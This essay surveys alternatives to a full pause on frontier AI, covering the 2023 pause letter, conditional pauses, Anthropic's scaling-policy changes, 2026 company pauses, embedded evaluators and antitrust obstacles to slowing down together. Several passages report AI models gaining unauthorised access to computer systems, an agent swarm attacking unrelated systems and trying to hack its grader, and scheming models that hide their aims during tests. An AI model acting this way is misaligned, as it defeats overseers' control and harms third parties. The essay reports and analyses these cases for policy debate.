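# Alternatives to a full pause on advanced AI: cautious development, shared awareness of danger, and whether AI's course can be influenced

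## What a full pause would be, and what has been proposed in its place

To make the AI systems now in dispute, a company trains a model, which is a very large network of adjustable numbers. Thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting those numbers until the model predicts text well and can carry out tasks. No programmer writes the model's behaviour, and the people who train it can neither fully explain nor reliably predict what it will do. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was one in March 2023 but stopped being one long ago. Only a few companies build frontier models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

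Many people inside and outside those companies think later models could do catastrophic harm. Somebody might use one to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or a model might pursue aims its makers never intended and escape their control. Faster progress makes both risks worse, and people fear it will come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build better AI models, which can then do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

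Capability restraint covers any choice, by one actor or several together, to develop AI more slowly or less far than they could. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the basic reasoning in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Making AI safe takes time, and developers fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. A single company can restrain itself by "burning a lead", which means spending its head start over competitors on safety work, or by dropping out of the race and accepting that it will fall behind. Collective restraint needs an agreement, a law or some other pressure that binds several developers at once.

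In a full pause, all developers would stop making frontier models more capable, for either a fixed or an open-ended period. People could still use existing models, and companies could still sell them.

### The 2023 letter and the argument over what "pause" meant

Until the end of 2022, people who feared extinction from AI seldom discussed slowing it down. They worked instead on the technical problem of making a very powerful AI benign. Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published by the research group AI Impacts, made slowing a respectable question among them. Grace's impression was that strategies for actively slowing AI had been "dismissed and ignored". A double standard bothered her most. Her colleagues would readily try to design a machine that could safely remake the world, but would reject the idea of persuading people not to build the dangerous version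 as requiring coordination among too many people.

Grace counted three different things as slowing down. AI progress in general might slow, for instance because funding fell. Researchers and money might move from riskier work to safer work. Or developers might halt a whole category of work until they had strong confidence in its safety, which for some systems could mean never. Only the third resembles a pause. She tentatively answered "probably" on whether to try any of these, and argued that societies hold back valuable technologies more often than people suppose. In the years after her essay appeared, slowing AI became a much more common aim in her field.

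The idea reached the newspapers three months later, in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI companies to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose it if the companies did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, while policymakers set up regulators, a system for tracking large stocks of computing power, and rules on liability for harm.

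The open letter calling for a pause asked for less than many people assume. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers did not want to ban AI research as a whole or products already on the market. The letter also gave little detail about how a pause would work, and Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories did not say how anyone would verify it.

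More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No pause followed. Six months later, the physicist Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which their executives were stuck.

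That same September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism invited researchers, forecasters and activists to debate a pause in writing for *AI Pause Debate Week* (2023). According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary, *Pause For Thought* (2023), all the participants thought AI was dangerous, perhaps dangerous enough to destroy the world, but they disagreed about what stopping it meant. They agreed on some of the mechanics. Governments would forbid models above some threshold, such as those trained with more compute (computing power) than GPT-4. They would enforce the rule at home by monitoring advanced chips, and abroad by refusing to export those chips to countries that did not join. Participants disagreed about whether a pause could work, whether it would help, and when it should begin and end.

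None of the participants would defend the six-month version, although several had signed the letter. Alexander gives three reasons. First, companies probably needed more than six months to prepare before training their next large model anyway, so the pause might not have slowed them down. Second, chips would keep improving during the pause, and when it ended, everyone would start using the better chips at once and progress would jump. Unused ability to advance quickly that builds up under a restriction is called an overhang. Third, the companies that cared most about safety were the most likely to honour a pause, so careless companies would gain on them.

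What participants did defend fell a long way apart:

- Some wanted to save the pause for the moment just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers would have advanced models to study, and to make it about as long as the leader's head start. If the West were on the verge and China two years behind, the West could afford a pause of slightly under two years.
- David Manheim wanted development to stop until governments had set up something like the US Food and Drug Administration for AI, which would let small systems through quickly and examine frontier models for signs of danger.
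- Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, lasting perhaps decades, on the view that a sufficiently clever AI could fool any regulator or do its damage from inside the test.
- Nora Belrose wanted no pause at all. She expected one to push research into less careful countries and to take from safety researchers the advanced models they needed to learn from.

Manheim opened the debate in *What's in a Pause?* (2023) by warning that agreeing or disagreeing with a policy that has no details means little. After the debate, he said he was most surprised by how misleading the terms had been, since many opponents were attacking something other than what supporters were suggesting. The word "pause" is still ambiguous, and people can argue about it at length without noticing that they don't yet disagree, because one has six months in mind and the other an indefinite halt. Holly Elmore, who founded the protest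 group PauseAI US, said in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that she means an indefinite global halt to developing anything more advanced than today's AI.

Manheim also concluded, more hopefully, that most of the disagreement was over predictions rather than values. People who expected AI to be controllable opposed a pause, and most of those who expected it to be uncontrollable seemed open to evidence that a particular system was safe.

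### The options in order of severity

Between doing nothing and banning the technology lie several proposals that people often run together.

| Option | Who acts | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | Nobody | Nothing | All development, as fast as money and chips allow |
| Voluntary caution by companies | Each company, under its own policy | Training or release that the company itself judges too dangerous | The rest of its work, and everything its competitors do |
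| Speed limit in law | A government, over the companies under its jurisdiction | Gains in capability above the permitted rate | Training, research and sales, at a slower rate |
| Conditional pause | Regulators, or companies that agreed on the tests beforehand | Work that makes frontier models more capable, from the danger sign until the safeguards exist | Everything until the sign appears; afterwards, safety research and use of existing models |
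| Temporary full pause | All frontier developers, or governments if developers refuse | Training of anything stronger than today's best models, for a set period | Use of existing models, work on smaller ones, safety research |
| Open-ended ban | Governments, probably by treaty | Development of superintelligence or, in stricter versions, of anything beyond today's models | Use of existing models; in most versions, narrow tools |

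This order is approximate, because a conditional pause stops nothing on the day a government enacts it but could last years longer than a six-month full pause if nobody manages to build the safeguards.

A speed limit is the legal form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier models gain capability. Amodei, who popularized the word "pacing", specifies that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable.

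A conditional pause is a halt that starts only when a stated danger sign appears and ends when stated safeguards exist. Testers must be able to measure the sign, which might be, for example, that a model completes 80% of the steps needed to copy itself onto new computers and keep itself running there, with 80% reliability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls rules of this kind "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model acquires a given dangerous ability, then given protections must be in place. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind for themselves, and sixteen companies had announced they would have something similar by early 2025. Part of the appeal is that people can sign up to an if-then rule without agreeing on whether the danger is near.

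The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* defends responsible scaling policies (RSPs), under which a company may build larger models only if its tests show that going further is appropriate. The essay favours them over pause advocacy, which its author thought lacked "any sort of coherent policy position". But a company that writes such a policy also runs the tests and can rewrite the policy. The table therefore lists voluntary caution and a conditional pause separately, since the two can have the same wording but differ in whether anyone else can hold the company to it.

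One of the stricter proposals is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in 2025 as a follow-up to its 2023 letter, and which has gathered more than 134,000 signatures. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. The signatories want to prohibit its development until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Like a conditional pause, this ban has a condition for ending it, but it would apply to everyone from the start and last until the case for safety has been made, whereas a conditional pause takes effect only if a test shows danger.

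Carlsmith thinks the idea of a single pause misleads people on both sides, who imagine a stop, a burst of safety research, and then the same race resuming. He would prefer restraint that applies afresh at each new level of capability. He points out that any workable version must be able to approve systems that meet the standard as well as block those that don't. It can also steer development toward less dangerous systems by leaving developers free to build narrower or less autonomous ones. Advocates of a total ban can reply that this is too complicated to set up in time, and Carlsmith grants that they may be right.

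### Awareness as a different kind of proposal

Some people try to get companies, governments and the public to see the danger, instead of working on any of these rules. This approach restricts nothing itself. It belongs outside the table because it aims to change what the parties want to do, and a party that changed its mind might then choose any of the options in it.

Shared awareness of the danger might even make rules unnecessary. Grace gives the example of sand. People around the world eat hardly any, without a treaty or inspectors, because almost nobody who understands what sand is wants to eat it. If advanced AI would probably kill the people who build it along with everyone else, then building it is a bad choice even for someone with no rivals, and spreading good information could achieve much of what people usually expect from enforcement. Grace admits that this would not stop everyone,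 since some people are irrational and some have unusual values. The comparison also assumes that building AI is bad for the builder, which many developers reject. Someone who puts the danger at 5% and the profits at a trillion dollars would not think building it is as clearly bad for them as eating sand.

The other proposals also depend on awareness, because people have to want them before they can happen. Carlsmith calls widespread political will "the first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint. It is hard for people in the debate to judge how far opinion can move, but Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), recalls that when she began organising in 2023, AI safety experts around her in Berkeley told her a pause was almost impossible, technically and politically. By 2026 she could cite Mitt Romney, a former presidential candidate, calling the risk of extinction from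 AI the country's "highest and most urgent national priority". She is a campaigner choosing her own examples, and a shift in political rhetoric does not mean that companies have changed what they build.

### Whether, when, and by whom

People who say that nobody can influence the course of AI may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

They may mean that nobody can affect *whether* a capability ever arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which Grace quotes in a note, is a version of this claim. It holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Much of the 2023 debate assumed this. Alexander reports that most participants agreed any pause would be temporary, because chips and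 training methods keep improving until a small computer can do what once took a warehouse full of computers.

The conjecture does not cover timing. Even if a capability is certain to arrive, whether it arrives in 2030 or 2060 could determine whether anyone has learned to control it. While writing up the debate, Alexander tried out a forecasting model that put the arrival of transformative AI at 2040. When he restricted the world's computing power as severely as the model allowed, the date moved to 2070. Those dates now look late, but the exercise illustrates how a restriction could delay AI by decades without preventing it. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to overlook this difference between delay and prevention, and to reason that a delay is worth roughly nothing if it cannot last forever. She would gladly take a couple of years, since each one gives eight billion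 people more time in which some of them might do something useful.

Without delaying AI development, a developer can also influence who builds a capability and under what safeguards, for instance by testing a model more carefully before releasing it. Amodei bases his case for building AI on this kind of influence. He holds that the chance of disaster depends on choices made by the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed.

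Most of the options in the table aim mainly at timing or safeguards. Only the open-ended ban could determine whether superintelligence is ever built, and even most of its supporters include a way to lift it. An option aimed at one of these outcomes can also affect the others. If only the most careful companies pause, superintelligence may arrive hardly any later, and developers who take fewer precautions may gain the lead.

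## The case for caution led by the developers themselves

The people who run careful AI companies see that last worry as a reason to keep building frontier models. Several companies can build them, so if a careful one quits, the main effect is to lose that company's caution. Amodei thinks the danger depends on developers' choices, including which safeguards they put in place, how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He argues that if Anthropic makes these choices well and gets its rivals to do the same, the world faces less risk from AI than it would if Anthropic did not exist.

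Beneath StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the commenter RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on this argument. In the example, AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if your company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60%, which makes it a bad bet even though a 20% chance of disaster is horrifying. The conclusion depends entirely on the gap between those two figures, and company leaders are badly placed to judge how much safer they are than their competitors, since they can all believe that they are the careful ones. The calculation also treats the speed of the race as fixed, although a strong competitor makes everyone else hurry.

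### The race to the top

Amodei calls his strategy the "race to the top". He means that a company can show that a responsible practice is possible and then use competition to spread it. The term does not refer to building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

A company adopts a safety practice, such as publishing a detailed analysis of the risks its models pose. Some people with offers from several AI companies choose that company because of the practice. Amodei asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and he writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes reward it too. Rivals then adopt it to avoid losing people and business. Once most of the industry has adopted it, legislators can require it without being told that it can't be done.

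The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but thinks it could mislead a rival about what recruits care about. People who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever they think Anthropic is proud of.

The best evidence that rivals copy safety practices is the responsible scaling policy (RSP), which Anthropic was the first to publish, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies later built filters like Anthropic's against requests for help with biological weapons. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI count eleven other companies with such frameworks and trace parts of the laws in California, New York and the European Union to them. This is an achievement,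 but it doesn't show that a rival would copy a practice that threatened its place in the race, because publishing a framework requires little sacrifice and Anthropic describes the cost of its filters as reasonable.

Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. A leading company can do more to improve other companies' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this imperfectly but that its record still vindicates the approach, since it has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic's rivals follow it both in adopting better safety practices and in racing toward superintelligence. If even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate", as he believes, spreading them does little to make up for the extra speed. Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can set an example, though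 a less powerful one, which weakens the argument for being first.

### Promising in advance to stop

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from if-then commitments and grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels. For example, if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to apply the third level, ASL-3. This level required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the model.

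Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of if-then rules in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. He would have had the world pause AI then, but he did not expect enough people to share his estimate of the danger, and he thought they could still agree on if-then rules. He now works at Anthropic and led the later rewriting of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes three original goals. The first was to make companies work hard to put in place safeguards they had publicly called necessary, because lacking them would be embarrassing. The second was to give regulators a set of tried practices to draw on, and the third was to help everyone learn more about which models are dangerous. He says that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal, although many people assumed it was.

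Embarrassment has pushed a developer to act at least once. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Getting them to work meant persuading many teams with other priorities to change how they ran the product. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the RSP, though he is unsure the result justified the effort.

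It proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to bring to governments and rivals. Instead, it had reason to take precautions itself but only a weak case that others should.

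The higher levels caused a different problem. Anthropic's staff expected that they might soon need to protect models from theft by the most capable governments, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, potentially for years. Declaring that a model had reached one of these levels could therefore badly damage the company. Because the people measuring the danger would also have to stop if they found it, Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

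### What Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to keep out hostile governments. It also promised Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it went ahead with them, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals on which it publicly grades itself.

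The old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic allowed itself from the start to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the common impression that the promise was binding.

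Anthropic had also revised the terms before. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported when Claude 4 Opus came out that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. There were arguments for each change, but anyone relying on a company's promise has to consider that the company can change it. Anthropic still calls the RSP its voluntary policy and keeps a separate framework for what the law requires.

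Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first. A pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would provoke the same reaction if the company deployed the model anyway. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On a closer reading they viewed it more favourably, mainly because they thought the Roadmap and Risk Reports made Anthropic more open and helped to compensate for the lost promise to pause. They had already doubted that the company would keep that promise, and they preferred honesty about its constraints. They still note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it must submit its Risk Reports to outside review only under narrow conditions.

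### Burning a lead and dropping out

A company that is ahead can slow down without falling behind, and Anthropic still promises this kind of restraint. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.

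"Highly capable" is a demanding standard that can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress is running at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research, and is likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

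The size of a developer's lead limits how much safety work it can do before others catch up. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Carlsmith adds that if everyone races to gain a lead they can later use for safety work, nobody may have much of one.

A company that drops out of the race and accepts falling behind can stop for as long as it likes. Carlsmith suggests that its leaders might refuse to be the people who destroy humanity even if someone else will do it anyway, want to take a little pressure off the race, or follow the policy they wish everyone in their position would follow. The company could keep publishing safety research, probably with more of its resources than before. But the companies still racing would pose the same danger, and Anthropic argues that the least careful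 of them would then set the pace.

### What the companies have stopped so far

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work, in several cases after models got into computer systems they should not have entered. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents that included unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had also suspended some cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had already announced a pause in August, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) it described a wider one in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

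| When, in 2026 | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of some unreleased models, and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | Two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Eleven days |
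| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training | At least six weeks |
| From November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| Trial announced in November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for research on making models more capable | 14 days per model |

The November delay differs from the earlier stops because, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. Anthropic decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security for its weights than it had at the time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company might extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than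 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by doing this. One LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another, Jacob Young, replied that using the delay as cover would be egregious after so public a statement, and that somebody inside would probably expose it. The transfer of staff is harder to dismiss, since engineers who work on security are not making the next model more capable. The waiting period is a more modest step, since Anthropic is trying 14 days and Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90.

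### Outside evaluators and what they can publish

A company can make its promises easier to check by giving outsiders inside access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access close to that of employees. It argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could study the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It added that evaluators should be experts and hold no shares in the company they assess.

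Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explained that these groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but that OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

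These limits soon affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question close to the centre of the worry about recursive self-improvement. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable safety reason, though a company that only wanted to protect its secrets would also give it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

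Dave Karpf thinks such arrangements can't work unless the government enforces them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Without that threat, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that an evaluator who does similar work beside its engineers for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there.

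METR was willing to publish the extent of the redactions, which is weak evidence that it has not been captured, since a captured auditor would have kept quiet. But METR still cannot impose penalties. If it found that Anthropic had broken a promise, it could tell the public, and then someone else would have to act. Amodei does not really dispute this, since he wants a law to make embedded evaluators mandatory.

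### Money, and the charge that Anthropic is not safe

Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to commercial ambition. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". A listed company has shareholders who expect growth, so the financial cost of each month of restraint is now visible.

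So far investors have tolerated caution. Anthropic's shares, which began trading on 19 November, rose about 7% at the opening after the company announced the six-week delay. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders who accept a six-week delay might react very differently to a two-year one.

Just before the listing, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited promises the company had dropped in February. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, along with people who want AI to advance faster. On the day of the listing,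 more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them.

Anthropic's defenders can't answer this charge by comparing it with its rivals, because it could be the most careful frontier company and still not be a safe one. Anthropic concedes much of this in its own policy. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk from AI able to automate research, but says it cannot by itself guarantee how safe such AI will be.

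### Whether a company could show that its AI is safe

One could hope that a responsible company would stop when it could no longer demonstrate safety. It could do so with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system or activity is safe enough. A high-assurance case would have to show that the chance of catastrophe is tiny, perhaps a quarter of one percent. Companies are unlikely to be able to make such a case for AI that outperforms the best human experts if they build it within a few years.

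They would first have to prevent theft. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judges that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". They would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model behaves well during tests while hiding other aims. Even if very favourable results lowered the estimated chance of scheming to 3%, a company would still need further evidence strong enough to cut the risk twelvefold, such as evidence that its monitoring would catch a scheming model. Gathering it could take years, and by then the company would no longer be at the frontier.

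Karnofsky sees a real chance that researchers will come to understand the risks very well, perhaps with AI doing much of the work, and a real chance that they will be left with an educated guess. He still thinks it would be a mistake for Anthropic to commit to stopping alone if that happens. People who support Anthropic because they expect it to halt when it cannot show that its AI is safe are therefore relying on something it no longer promises.

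### When rivals do not match the commitment

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can already show that they have contained the risk and it must catch up. Neither promise covers the situation that worries people most, a close race against a careless rival, in which Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard with resources Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to equal it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

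Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not expect any frontier company to slow down significantly alone because of a policy of this kind. The stops later that year do not clearly prove him wrong, because the companies made them after incidents or at their own discretion, and they lasted only weeks. A six-week delay is a serious sacrifice for a company whose nearest rival is three months behind, and it uses up the whole lead if the rival is six weeks behind. Karnofsky also thinks that some companies close to the frontier would treat another's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

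A voluntary commitment can still get a company to build safeguards it would otherwise have neglected, and it can give outsiders a standard to hold the company to. But it cannot slow a competitor that has made no such commitment, and the more it holds the company back, the stronger the reason to abandon it once that competitor catches up. The companies largely accept these limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. Karnofsky, defending Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, wrote that regulators might respond by thinking "We can't leave this up to the companies", and that they would be right.

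## The case for a speed limit set by law

Many people who want AI to advance more slowly would rather have a government set the pace, because a company that slows down alone mostly gives up its place to rivals. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls this a collective action problem, in which all the companies might be better off slowing down but each has a reason to keep going. They would therefore have to slow down together, either by agreement or by law.

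### Why the companies can't simply agree

American antitrust law makes an agreement between AI companies risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", meaning they don't consider any justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example, and a promise by AI companies to stop developing and releasing products looks a lot like one.

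Felstead, an antitrust researcher, thinks the legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models, and everybody resumes after meeting defined safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, but no company can count on the others to stop. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The features that would make a pause work, such as duties to notify rivals and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that the companies have made an agreement.

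A safety motive might not be a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the proven harm.

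On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies understood the risk, and the work that followed as proof of intent.

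The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration suspected them of trying to keep out competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need an exemption, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can accommodate genuine safety cooperation. Felstead wants clearer guidance from regulators but not a general exemption.

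A statute would avoid most of this dispute. As Felstead points out, companies that obey a binding legal requirement are plainly not conspiring with one another. This is a good argument for a law even if every frontier company already wants to slow down.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September 2026 Amodei argued for pacing because of the recent acceleration of AI and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, meaning getting models to pursue the aims their makers intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

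His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work, as Anthropic has since begun to do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everybody complies.

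In November, Amodei followed this with five principles for American legislation. Under the first three, companies would have to assess the risk whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test and audit the models, and evaluators embedded in each company would check that its safeguards worked as described.

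The fourth principle is a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei would impose a waiting period, described below. The fifth principle is pacing the frontier. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says Amodei finds it more promising to block models that cross capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety than to cap research compute.

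Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects disputes over such decisions whatever the procedure, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. But Lifland still prefers government decisions to letting companies weigh the public's interests against their own.

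### The milestones behind the proposals

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows how pacing would work. Endorsing the idea is much easier than defending any particular mechanism, and most mechanisms have obvious flaws.

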